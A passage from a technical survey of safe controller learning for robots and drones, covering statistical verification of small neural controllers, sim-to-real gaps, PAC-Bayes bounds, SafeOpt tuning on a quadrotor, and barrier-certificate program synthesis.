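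Among the quadrotor controllers that passed, larger networks tended to have smaller verified regions. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating a gradient in many dimensions. With 100 noise vectors, the formula for random search directions gives a cosine of about 0.83 between the estimated and true gradients for the smallest quadrotor network, which has 44 weights, but only 0.24 for 1,604 weights. The curriculum limits the number of updates in each round and fixes an axis when they run out, so slower learning leads to a smaller region. A larger network might well catch up with more time.

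The comparison with SAC has a similar problem, because the methods used very different amounts of computation. The evolution strategy used up to 1,000 processor cores, for roughly 1 to 4 hours on the cart-pole and sometimes more than 10 on the quadrotor. Each gradient baseline trained for one million time steps, which took about 3 hours on a single, faster core. At 500 steps per episode, that is 2,000 episodes, enough for only about four clean checks of 459 episodes each. The baselines also had no counterexamples to train on. The table therefore shows what each procedure achieved with the resources it had, but is weak evidence about whether gradient methods can train small networks.

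Other work suggests that they can. *HyperPPO* (2023) describes a gradient-trained controller with a single hidden layer of 4 neurons that flew a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor, along random curves with high success rates. It trained for 500 million steps, compared with 1 million for the SAC baselines.

### Running on a microcontroller

Engineers often shrink a large network after training by removing connections or rounding its weights. Either change can alter the controller's actions, so a certificate for the original network no longer applies. Cao and colleagues avoid this by training and verifying the network at its final size.

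The programs for 40 networks, measured on a Nordic development board with a 128 MHz processor, took up between 0.5 and 7.5 kB of storage and at most 304 bytes of working memory. Computing one action took 10 to 259 microseconds, so even the slowest network used only 2.6% of the 10 milliseconds between actions at 100 Hz. Each network's time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds from one action to the next because the program performs the same operations for every input. This regularity matters for a hard constraint because a correct action that arrives late can still cause a crash. Power consumption ranged from 0.69 to 1.04 milliwatts, including about 0.68 milliwatts that the chip uses when idle.

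Neural flight control on microcontrollers predates Cao and colleagues' work. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) used PPO to train a 12 kB network that ran about 730 times per second on a 216 MHz chip. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) reports 93 microseconds per action for a network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Cao and colleagues' networks are smaller, and most have a statistical certificate.

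### Verified controllers that crashed

The residual design did best in simulation. Its quadrotor controllers passed verification at all five sizes and both control rates. On average, their regions filled 94% of the available room at 50 Hz and 87% at 100 Hz. The verified controllers without a linear part averaged 82% and 86%.

For the hardware tests, Cao and colleagues chose the best verified candidate from each method, weighting verified return and region size equally. The network trained by the evolution strategy alone stabilised the cart-pole at both 50 Hz and 100 Hz and completed the quadrotor's waypoint course. The residual quadrotor controller crashed at both rates. On the cart-pole, the residual design oscillated slightly at 50 Hz and continuously at 100 Hz. The gradient-trained controllers that passed verification also oscillated or became unstable.

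Cao and colleagues blame model mismatch. The linear controller comes from an approximate model and stays fixed during training, so the network learns a correction that makes their sum work in the simulator. Suppose the linear controller pushes 20% too weakly in simulation, and the network learns to add the missing force. If the real motors are stronger than the simulated ones, the linear controller may already push hard enough, and the correction makes the drone overshoot. As evidence, they cite tests in Gazebo, where the mismatch was small and the residual controller outperformed the plain network.

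This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the curriculum study, a linear controller from the same kind of model completed the real course on its own when the fan was off, so the linear part alone doesn't explain the crash. Its interaction with the learned correction is a more likely cause. The plain network trained in a simulator with the same errors, yet it flew successfully. Testing a residual controller with a more accurate linear model would help identify the cause. Only one controller per method flew at each rate, so the result doesn't show that residual controllers crash in general.

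It does show that a large verified region is not a reliable sign that a controller is ready for use. By Curcio, Cao and Caccamo's proposed criterion, the residual design should have been at least as safe to fly as the plain network.

The crash doesn't contradict the certificate, which describes episodes in the simulator. Let g be the fraction of scenarios in which a controller is safe in the simulator but unsafe on the real machine. Then

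real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + g

Verification limits the first term to ε but does not limit g. Running more clean episodes in the simulator would reduce ε but leave g unchanged. Random noise in training can reduce g by making the controller less sensitive to small errors, but it is a poor substitute for training with persistent errors, such as a motor that always pushes too hard.

### Evidence from the real machine

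The most direct remedy is to run the certificate's test on the hardware. For the cart-pole, 299 runs of 20 seconds would take about 100 minutes plus resets. If none failed, they would show with 95% confidence that the real failure rate is at most 1%. But each run must start from a randomly drawn position, angle, speed and angular velocity. Cao and colleagues considered exhaustive resets impractical and tested a few difficult cases instead.

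*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) instead measures the mismatch, widens the simulator's predictions by that amount, and verifies controllers against the widened model. Its hardware demonstrations, on small wheeled robots and a four-legged one, all succeeded. The measurement has to capture randomness as well as average error. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller whose design allowed for a measured gap but assumed the simulator had no randomness. In 1,000 Gazebo runs from the same starting state, the simulated robot hit an obstacle in 44. Their own method bounds the average difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator, so it still relies on the simulator being close to reality.

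Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a safety guarantee that holds however inaccurate the simulator is. A controller already known to be safe operates the real machine, and their method uses its recorded episodes to estimate how a new candidate would behave. Each recorded cost is weighted by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the preceding actions. They also spread the permitted error over successive candidates, a correction that SMC-ES lacks. The guarantee limits an expected cost, as in a CMDP, and the candidate has to behave much like the existing controller because small differences compound. If each of 500 actions were 1% more likely under the candidate, the cost recorded after the last action would count about 145 times as much. The method also needs stochastic controllers, whereas the verified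 networks on the cart-pole and quadrotor are deterministic.

A safety mechanism can also act while the robot is running. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) tested a shield, a verified component that overrides dangerous actions, on a real wheeled robot indoors. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield and collided in 27.8% of episodes without it. It reached its goal equally often in both cases. Eighteen episodes without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 15%, at 95% confidence. The stronger safety claim rests on the shield's proof, which assumes that the safety sensors are correctly calibrated.

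## PAC-Bayes control: a guarantee for environments not seen in training

SMC-ES certifies a controller by running it on scenarios not used in training, whereas PAC-Bayes control computes a guarantee from the same runs it uses to choose the controller. PAC-Bayes control is meant for robots that have to work in new environments. An engineer might have a sample of 1,000 obstacle courses and want an upper bound on the average cost in new courses from the same source. The average on the sample is too optimistic, because a controller chosen for doing well on those courses may have done so partly by luck.

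PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Machine learning researchers developed PAC-Bayes bounds for tasks such as classifying images, and *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) adapted them to robots. *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) then combined them with an evolution strategy to train neural networks that steer by depth images.

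### The bound

An environment is a scenario that also specifies the obstacles or terrain. Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1. The bound applies to a probability distribution over controllers, and the robot draws a controller from this distribution each time it enters a new environment. The engineer fixes one distribution, the prior P₀, before looking at the N training environments, and chooses another, the posterior P, afterwards. Despite the names, Bayes' rule need not connect the two. With confidence 1 − δ,

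C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ)] / 2N )

- C_D(P) is the average cost in new environments, which nobody can compute directly.
- C_S(P) is the average cost in the training environments.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(P/P₀) over controllers drawn from P. It measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior and is zero if they are identical. If the prior gives 50 controllers equal probability and the posterior puts everything on one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9.
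- ln(2√N / δ) grows as the engineer demands more confidence.

The divergence term corrects for choosing the posterior after seeing the data. It grows as the posterior puts more weight on controllers that did well on the sample, because they may have done well partly by luck.

Suppose there are 1,000 environments, the training cost is 0.05, the divergence is 5 and δ is 0.01. The logarithm is then 8.75, so the fraction is 13.75 / 2,000 = 0.0069 and its square root is 0.083. The bound is 0.05 + 0.083, or about 0.13.

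Veer and Majumdar also use a second bound, (√(C_S + R) + √R)², where R is the fraction under the square root in the first bound. The second bound is tighter whenever it is below 0.25, and here it gives 0.103. Both formulas simplify a sharper inequality that must be solved numerically. Majumdar and colleagues use that inequality for their final figures, and here it gives 0.095.

### An evolution strategy, then a convex program

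The bound's usefulness depends largely on the prior. The drone's network has 13,943 trainable weights. If training moved each of them by one standard deviation of a normal prior, the divergence would be about 7,000. Even with 4,000 environments, the square root would be 0.93, and the bound would guarantee almost nothing. Veer and Majumdar therefore split their environments into two groups, use one to learn a good prior, and compute the bound on the other. This is valid because the prior has to be independent only of the second group.

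The first stage trains the prior with an evolution strategy, which learns a mean and a noise level for every weight. For the drone, this stage used 480 environments and 50 pairs of noisy copies, so each update took 48,000 simulated flights. For the quadruped, it used only 10 terrains and 5 pairs.

The second stage draws 50 networks from the prior and keeps their weights fixed. It runs each network in all N remaining environments and records its average cost. An optimiser then chooses 50 probabilities, one per network, that minimise the bound. Average cost is linear in these probabilities and the divergence is convex, so the problem reduces to a series of convex programs, which standard software solves without getting stuck in local optima. Solving took about one second. With 4,000 environments, the 200,000 simulated runs needed to measure the costs took about 27 minutes for the drone and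 nearly 9 hours for the quadruped.

Neither stage differentiates through the simulator. The evolution strategy needs only the cost of each episode, and the convex program needs only a list of 50 average costs. An evolution strategy suits this method because it already produces a distribution over controllers, which the bound requires. Veer and Majumdar point out that their physics engine rules out backpropagation through the simulation, but that is a weaker reason for their choice, since policy gradient methods don't need it either.

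### The drone and the quadruped

The drone flies through a simulated tunnel cluttered with cylinders of random size, position and orientation. Its network takes a depth image of 50 by 50 pixels and picks one of 25 precomputed manoeuvres. The cost is 1 − t/T, where t is the time of the first collision and T is the 12-second limit. The quadruped, a small simulated robot called Minitaur, walks over slopes of up to 35 degrees. Every half second, a network with 944 weights sets its stride, steering and stepping speed. Its cost is the fraction of a 6-metre course left after 10 seconds.

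The table gives the bounds at 99% confidence, along with the average cost that Veer and Majumdar measured in new environments (5,000 for the drone).

| Training environments (second stage) | Drone, bound | Drone, measured | Quadruped, bound | Quadruped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.02% | 18.34% | 23.87% | 18.31% |
| 2,000 | 22.99% | 18.42% | 21.93% | 18.29% |
| 4,000 | 21.55% | 18.43% | 20.73% | 17.81% |

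All six bounds held, and the gap narrowed to about 3 percentage points. Quadrupling the number of environments tightened the bound but hardly improved the robots' performance, because the second stage can only reweight the 50 networks it receives.

### What an average leaves out

Veer and Majumdar interpret the last row of the drone results as a guarantee that the drone will get through 78.45% of unseen obstacle courses on average. Their cost function supports a weaker claim, that the drone flies for at least 78.45% of the time limit on average before hitting something. A drone that crashed after 9.5 seconds in every course would satisfy the bound. A flight without a collision has a cost of 0 and no flight has a cost above 1, so the collision rate is at least the average cost. At least 18% of the test flights must therefore have ended in a collision.

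A cost of 1 for any collision and 0 otherwise avoids this problem, since its average is the collision rate. Majumdar and colleagues used such a cost to choose among 50 simple steering rules for a simulated ground vehicle that turns away from nearby obstacles. The bound on the collision rate, again with 99% confidence, was 17.8% with 100 training environments and 9.6% with 10,000, while the measured rate stayed between 8% and 9%. These bounds are statistical certificates in the same sense as those of SMC-ES, but with an ε of about 10% or more instead of 1%.

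The bound also averages over the random choice of controller. Suppose the posterior assigns a probability of 0.9 to networks that never crash and 0.1 to one that always does. The average crash rate is 0.1, but an engineer who draws one network and uses it permanently has a 10% chance of installing the one that always crashes. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic controllers may be preferable where safety is critical.

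*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues, 2025) removes this second average. Its bound covers the particular controller drawn, so an engineer can draw once and keep the result. The confidence level accounts for the randomness of both the draw and the sample. The bound replaces the divergence with ln(P/P₀) at that controller. If this logarithm is 5 and the other numbers are as in the worked example, the bound is 0.124.

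Their neural controllers also keep the system stable whatever the weights, so disturbances of limited total size can't make its state grow without limit. This is proven and doesn't depend on the sample, but it requires known dynamics and a system that is already stable or has been stabilised beforehand. Stability doesn't rule out collisions, which count only towards the average cost. The training method uses gradients.

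### Testing one controller on fresh environments

If the engineer fixes a single controller before drawing the test environments, the bound needs no divergence term. In the sharper inequality, ln(1/δ) = 4.6 then replaces the worked example's 13.75. For an average cost of 0.05 over 1,000 environments, the bound falls from 0.095 to 0.074. The difference is larger when failures are rare. Certifying a fixed controller at ε = δ = 1% takes 459 clean episodes, while a posterior with a divergence of 5 needs almost 1,400. The square-root formula is especially loose when failures are rare, because with 1,000 environments its bound is at least 0.066 even if the training cost and the divergence are both zero.

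For the same controller and the same number of environments, fresh tests therefore give the tighter bound. But test environments can't also be used for training. In the worked example, 335 test environments would give as tight a bound as PAC-Bayes gets from all 1,000, provided the average cost is the same. PAC-Bayes is the better choice only if training on the remaining 665 would produce a noticeably worse controller than training on all 1,000. This is plausible when environments, such as scans of real buildings, are expensive to collect.

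This was not the case for the drone, whose simulator could generate any number of obstacle courses. Training on more of them did not change the measured cost. The 5,000 test flights alone support a bound of about 20.1% at 99% confidence, lower than the 21.55% from PAC-Bayes.

The experiments didn't need random controllers either. The 50 networks were fixed before the second stage, so an engineer could apply the ordinary test bound to each with δ/50 in place of δ and install the one with the lowest cost. The logarithm would then be ln(50/0.01) = 8.5. The corresponding PAC-Bayes term is at least 8.75 with 1,000 environments and grows with N, so this simpler method would have given a tighter bound in every row of the table, and that bound would have applied to a single deterministic network.

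PAC-Bayes has a clearer advantage when the posterior covers a continuous range of weights, because δ can't be divided among infinitely many controllers. Majumdar and colleagues trained such a posterior for a simulated robot arm that grasps objects, using gradient descent on a smooth substitute for the yes-or-no cost. With 2,000 training objects, the bound on the failure rate was 29.4%, and the arm failed on 18% of 1,000 new objects. A network trained without the divergence term failed on 22%, so penalising the divergence may also have reduced overfitting, though the comparison involves only one controller of each kind.

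Recent work on fixed controllers also moves away from bounding averages. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the probability that a controller falls below a chosen performance level on a new task. The bound accounts for the error in estimating performance on each sampled task from a limited number of random episodes. A bound on how often performance is unacceptable is closer to a hard constraint than a bound on average cost is.

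### New environments from a different source

All these guarantees assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training sample. Majumdar and colleagues relax this assumption by allowing the new distribution to differ by up to a stated KL divergence. They trained the ground vehicle mostly among narrower obstacles and tested it among obstacles whose average radius was 0.11 m larger. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, and the measured rate was 8.2%. More data can't close this gap, because even if the engineer knew the collision rate on the training distribution exactly (about 5.5%), the permitted shift would leave the bound near 17%.

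In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) object that such a penalty is the same for every controller, even though some are more sensitive to change than others. They measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the disturbances have to move, and multiply this distance by the controller's sensitivity to disturbances. Minimising their bound therefore favours less sensitive controllers. The bound also works for costs without an upper limit.

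The test used a simulated linear system with two state variables, over 10 time steps. When the average disturbance shifted, the measured cost exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for every size of training set. The new bound held, and the controller trained with it also had a lower cost. However, the shift stayed within the distance the bound allowed for. An engineer with a real machine has to guess that distance, and the sensitivity calculation applies only to linear systems.

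Veer and Majumdar tested their controllers only in simulation, but Majumdar and colleagues also flew a real drone, a 75-gram Parrot Swing, around cylinders in a netted area. They chose among 100 steering rules using 1,000 simulated environments, which gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The drone carried no obstacle sensor, so a motion-tracking system calculated what a depth sensor would have measured. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. The guarantee covers only simulated courses, and the team didn't allow for the difference between the simulator and the real drone.

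## SafeOpt on a quadrotor: avoiding violations during training

The methods described so far train in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, and most of their guarantees depend on the simulator's accuracy. SafeOpt runs every trial on the real machine, which removes the simulator's errors but means that every trial must be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the algorithm for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for spinal cord injuries, where a bad trial hurts a patient. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) adapted it to tune a drone's controller in flight.

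Both papers treat the task as maximising an unknown function f(x). For a drone, x is a short list of controller parameters and f(x) is the performance they give. A trial returns f(x) plus noise. The parameters are safe if f(x) is at least h, a threshold the engineer chooses. The engineer must also supply at least one safe set of parameters to start from, though these may perform badly.

### Predicting an untried controller

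A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function's values at unmeasured points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It treats the function's values at all points as random variables with a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between the values at any two points, and this correlation decreases as the distance between them grows. One measurement therefore narrows the range of plausible values nearby but leaves distant points about as uncertain as before.

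Suppose that before any trial, every value has mean 0 and standard deviation s, and that the measurement noise has variance v. After one measurement y, the prediction at a point whose correlation with the measured point is ρ has

mean μ = ρy · s² / (s² + v)

variance σ² = s² · (1 − ρ² · s² / (s² + v))

With s = 10, v = 1, y = 12 and ρ = 0.88, the prediction is about 10.5 with a standard deviation of 4.8. Further measurements combine in the same way, with matrices in place of the single numbers.

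Bayesian optimisation uses such predictions to find the maximum of a function in few trials. A common version tries the point where μ + βσ is highest (with β = 2, for example). This favours points that are promising or unexplored, and unexplored points are often far from any setting known to work. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that an ordinary Bayesian optimiser would have begun their drone experiment with an unstable controller.

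### Three trials with one gain

SafeOpt only tries settings from a safe set, which in the version for drones contains every setting whose lower bound μ − βσ is at or above the threshold. A setting in this set is a candidate if it may be the optimum, because its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound. It is also a candidate if it may enlarge the set, because a good result there would lift the lower bound of some excluded setting above the threshold. SafeOpt tries the candidate with the widest interval.

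In this example, a controller has a single gain (the number that multiplies the measured error), which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The threshold is 0 and gain 1 is known to be safe. As above, s is 10, v is 1 and β is 2, and the correlation between gains a distance d apart is e^(−d²/8). The table shows the interval for each gain after each trial.

| Gain | Trial 1: gain 1 scores 12 | Trial 2: gain 2 scores 15 | Trial 3: gain 3 scores 8 |
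|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 to 13.9 | 10.1 to 14.0 | 10.4 to 14.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 to 20.1 | 12.9 to 16.8 | 12.3 to 15.9 |
| 3 | −8.7 to 23.2 | 7.1 to 20.7 | 6.5 to 10.4 |
| 4 | −15.1 to 22.8 | −3.6 to 23.5 | −6.4 to 6.6 |

After trial 1, only gains 1 and 2 have lower bounds above 0. SafeOpt tries gain 2 next because it has the wider interval. Gain 2 scores 15, which brings gain 3 into the safe set. Gain 3 now has the widest interval, so SafeOpt tries it next, and its low score shows that performance falls from gain 2 to gain 3. Gain 4 stays outside the safe set, and would stay outside even if a second trial of gain 3 scored 10.4, the top of gain 3's interval. SafeOpt has found that gain 2 is probably the best without trying gain 4.

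Sui and colleagues' original version uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much performance can change per unit of distance between settings, to certify new settings as safe. If L is 8, the lower bound of 12.9 at gain 2 guarantees performance of at least 4.9 at gain 3, but only −3.1 at gain 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L because they regarded it as one more number to tune.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

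Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried satisfies f(x) ≥ h and the search comes within a chosen distance of the best safely reachable value after a finite number of trials. The proof requires the following:

- At least one starting setting is safe.
- The engineer knows a Lipschitz constant for f.
- The engineer knows a bound B on the norm of f, a measure of how large and how wiggly the function is relative to the kernel.
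- The noise averages zero and never exceeds a known bound.
- β is large enough for all the intervals to hold at once.

The probability covers the whole series of trials, so SafeOpt does not need to divide δ among them as SMC-ES does. Gains are "safely reachable" if a chain of safe trials leads to them from the initial gains. If the best gains lie beyond a band of unsafe ones, SafeOpt will not find them. Runarsson and Yao's stochastic ranking crosses such bands by letting some candidates that violate the constraints survive, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

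The guarantee applies to f(x), the value without noise. This is what an engineer wants if the noise is only sensor error. But Berkenkamp and colleagues include noise mainly because the drone starts each flight from a slightly different position, so their noise includes real differences in performance between flights. A controller whose average performance is exactly at the threshold would fall below it in about half of its flights.

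A performance threshold is also a weaker requirement than a hard constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that unstable controllers usually perform so badly that the threshold excludes them. This is reasonable, but a stable drone could meet the threshold and still touch a wall. The researchers mention an extension with separate limits on states and inputs. To express a hard constraint, an engineer could measure the drone's smallest distance to the wall during each flight and require it to stay positive, with a margin for variation between flights.

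### Thirty flights

The drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. The controller multiplied the position error by one gain and the velocity by another, and passed the sum to the manufacturer's software as a desired tilt. Berkenkamp and colleagues had no model of that software or of the system's delays, so they could not calculate the best gains in advance. Other controllers handled the remaining directions, and an overhead camera system measured the drone's motion.

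They divided the range from −0.6 to 0.1 into 10,000 combinations of the two gains, and deliberately left in positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. The search started at (−0.4, −0.4), which flew poorly but stayed stable. Further decreases would have made the drone unstable. Performance combined the errors in position, speed and tilt with the control effort, and the threshold was tied to the performance of the starting controller. (Read literally, the paper's formula puts the starting controller just below the threshold. The discussion implies that the threshold should be slightly lower than the starting performance, so that nearby settings can qualify.)

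The search ran 30 trials with β = 2, and none fell below the threshold. The first three were close together because one noisy result could certify only a small area around it as safe. The search then took larger steps across the safe set and finally concentrated near the best gains. The optimised controller moved the quadrotor quickly and smoothly to the new position.

The thirty trials of five seconds each took two and a half minutes of evaluated flight, far less than the evolution strategies need. Much of the difference comes from the kernel, which lets SafeOpt use each flight to estimate how untried gains would perform. However, this was a single successful series on one manoeuvre, and SafeOpt doesn't certify the finished controller for gusts or other manoeuvres. An engineer who needs safety at deployment would have to add a separate test, such as the 459 episodes without a violation required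 for a 1% statistical certificate.

### What β = 2 does to the guarantee

The theorem doesn't cover the flights either, because β = 2 is a rule of thumb. Sui and colleagues' formula for β contains the term 300γ · ln³(t/δ), where t is the trial number and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. In their notation, the interval extends √β standard deviations either way. For γ = 1 and δ = 1%, that is about 171 standard deviations at the first trial. With intervals that wide, the search in the one-gain example could never leave gain 1.

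In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaced the formula with a heuristic, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They tested the effect on 100 random functions of one variable, all with a norm of 10, using 10,000 runs of 20 trials for each function. The table compares β = 2 with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with a modern formula that is much tighter than Sui and colleagues' but still needs the norm bound B. The last row shows LoSBO, another of their algorithms.

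| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

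These violation rates show that β = 2 can fail badly even when the kernel is exactly right, but they don't carry over to the drone, whose performance function may be gentler than the random ones. An engineer can't find a better β by trial and error, because failed trials would be the crashes that the method is meant to prevent.

The modern formula restores the guarantee only if B is correct, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical way to obtain B from engineering knowledge. A cautious guess isn't a solution, since doubling B from 10 to 20 left two-thirds of the runs stuck at the start. The kernel matters too. When they assumed that correlations reach four times as far as they really do, roughly a tenth of the runs had violations. (The paper's figures of 12.57% for all runs and 9.43% for the worst function can't both be right.)

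LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. A trial at x with the result y certifies a setting x′ if

y − E − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible noise. With E = 2 and L = 8, the score of 15 at gain 2 certifies gain 3, because 15 − 2 − 8 = 5, but not gain 4, which gets −3. The score of 8 at gain 3 doesn't certify gain 4 either. If L and E are correct, this guarantee holds with certainty instead of high probability. The Gaussian process only chooses among certified settings, so a poor kernel or β wastes trials without endangering the machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), a follow-up, accordingly treats β as a setting that the engineer can tune freely.

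In exchange, LoSBO gives up the proof that the search will find the best reachable setting, and its safety depends on correct values for both L and E. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test functions, which is impossible on a real machine. They also rule out estimating it from trials, because those trials would already have to be safe. The follow-up suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation, but a simulation would bring back some of the dependence on a model that SafeOpt was supposed to remove. Performance can also drop sharply where a controller becomes unstable, and L has to be at least as large as the steepest slope of that drop. With an L that large, the algorithm may certify only tiny steps everywhere else.

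Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, produces "cautious" behaviour but doesn't enforce hard constraints. This description fits the drone flights. Caution may be enough when a crash would be inconvenient but not disastrous, and for such cases they recommend methods that allow a few failures in exchange for bolder exploration.

### Noise and early stopping

Several recent papers address the remaining assumptions, though they still tune few parameters. Noise in a controller's performance may vary from one setting to another and may occasionally be extreme, which breaks the usual assumption of uniform, well-behaved noise. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) use random samples to bound such noise with high probability, and prove that a search using this bound is safe. They tuned a controller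 for a Franka robot arm, but only in simulation.

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) returned to hardware, using a new way of computing the uncertainty intervals to tune the controller of a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum hinged at its end. The search caused no safety violations. As with the drone, the result is encouraging, but trials on one machine give little indication of how often the method would fail.

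*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) describes a less strict method. It screens a robot joint's gains with a stability calculation and stops a trial as soon as the motion starts to diverge, so unsafe trials can begin but end quickly. This is practical for a joint that can stop in place, but a drone that loses stability near the ground may have no time to recover.

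### From a few gains to many weights

Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid has 100 values for each gain. At that resolution, four gains would need 100 million combinations, and the 19 weights of the smallest cart-pole network Cao and colleagues tested would need 10³⁸. Fiedler and colleagues consider grid-based versions impractical above about three parameters. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review, gives the usual range for controller tuning as a few to several tens of parameters, far below the number of weights in a neural controller.

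One way around the limit is to keep the controller large but tune only a few numbers that determine it. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite earlier work that tuned the weights of a cost function, then used a standard design procedure to compute the controller from them. An engineer could similarly train a network in simulation and tune only a scale factor on its output in flight.

Fiedler and colleagues also removed the grid, in an algorithm called LoS-GP-UCB. Under LoSBO's rule, each trial establishes that a ball of settings around it is safe, so the safe set is a collection of balls, and an ordinary optimiser can search each ball for the next trial. The algorithm keeps LoSBO's guarantee. They tested it on mathematical functions of 2, 6 and 10 variables, with 100 trials per run, but compared it on those functions only with random search, a weak baseline. They also list earlier approaches, including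 a swarm-based search whose safety guarantee is only heuristic and a search along one line at a time that operators used to tune a particle accelerator.

Uchida and Hamano (2024), in *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, start from an evolutionary method instead. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that adapts both the centre and the shape of its noise, so it can take longer steps in directions that matter less. Their safe version fits a Gaussian process to the safety measurements and uses the steepest slope of the fit as an estimate of L. It then moves each new candidate to the nearest point that is safe according to this estimate. On benchmark functions, it suppressed unsafe trials, while existing methods had difficulty reducing them. Violations are still possible, because the estimate of L comes from the trials themselves and can miss a steep drop that the search hasn't reached yet. Fiedler and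 colleagues reject estimating L this way for hard constraints.

Log-barrier methods reach the largest numbers of parameters. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed theirs for high-dimensional problems in which safety during learning is crucial. In its simplest form, a log barrier replaces the objective f(x) with

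f(x) + η · ln c(x)

where c(x) is the remaining safety margin and η is a small positive weight. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. Its slope with respect to the margin is η/c, so with η = 1 the push away from the limit is 1 at a margin of 1 and 100 at a margin of 0.01. A penalty of the usual kind begins only after a violation, whereas the barrier acts before one.

The barrier alone doesn't prevent violations, because a long step could jump over the limit. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a survey, explains that the guarantee also needs a safe starting point, smooth functions, and prescribed rules for step size and sampling. Under these conditions, every iterate stays feasible with high probability. One variant uses only measured values, not derivatives, so it could in principle tune a neural controller on a real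 machine. The survey describes the method as practical in high-dimensional problems where safe Bayesian optimisation is not.

This variant has to estimate the slope by trying slightly altered parameters, as an evolution strategy does. The altered controllers must also be safe, so both the alterations and the steps must be small near the limit. The search aims for a stationary point, where the slope is zero, which may be only a local optimum. For their reinforcement learning tasks, Usmanova and colleagues claim only that the method is effective at minimising violations, not that it eliminates them.

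The other obstacle is the number of trials. The formula for random search directions implies that 200 episodes give only a rough estimate of the slope for 1,000 weights. At five seconds per flight, those episodes would take about 17 minutes of flying for one update, nearly seven times as long as Berkenkamp and colleagues' entire search for two gains.

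## Synthesised programs that prove and guard a neural controller

SafeOpt's guarantee comes from trials on the real machine, which limits it to tuning a few numbers. A proof starts from a mathematical model and can cover every starting state in a region for an unlimited time. Proofs about neural controllers are difficult because thousands of weights affect each action, and each action affects all later states. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, found existing network verifiers ineffective for such proofs. Their method leaves the network unchanged and proves that a much simpler program imitating it is safe. During operation, the program takes over whenever the network's next action would lead out of the region the proof covers.

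### Imitating the network by random search

The paper's main example is a pendulum that must stay upright, with a state made up of its angle η and angular velocity ω. Zhu and colleagues first train a network with a policy gradient method, so the network, which performs better than the synthesised program, still depends on gradient descent. The engineer then supplies a template for the program, here θ₁η + θ₂ω, and basic random search finds θ₁ and θ₂, starting from zero and using its usual paired update. The score measures how closely the program's actions match the network's in the states the program visits, instead of measuring the return, and includes a large fixed penalty for each unsafe state.

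For the pendulum, the search found the program −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes against the direction of the lean. Linear templates need at most 19 numbers per action across the paper's benchmarks, so the search avoids the difficulty evolution strategies have with many weights.

Having a network to imitate seems to make it easier to find a safe program. When the pendulum's action had to stay between −1 and 1, policy gradients and random search both failed to train a safe linear program directly, but imitation quickly found one. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting. This is a single example, and Mania and colleagues used random search to train linear walking controllers without a network to imitate.

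### Three conditions for a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a function E of the state that satisfies three conditions:

1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
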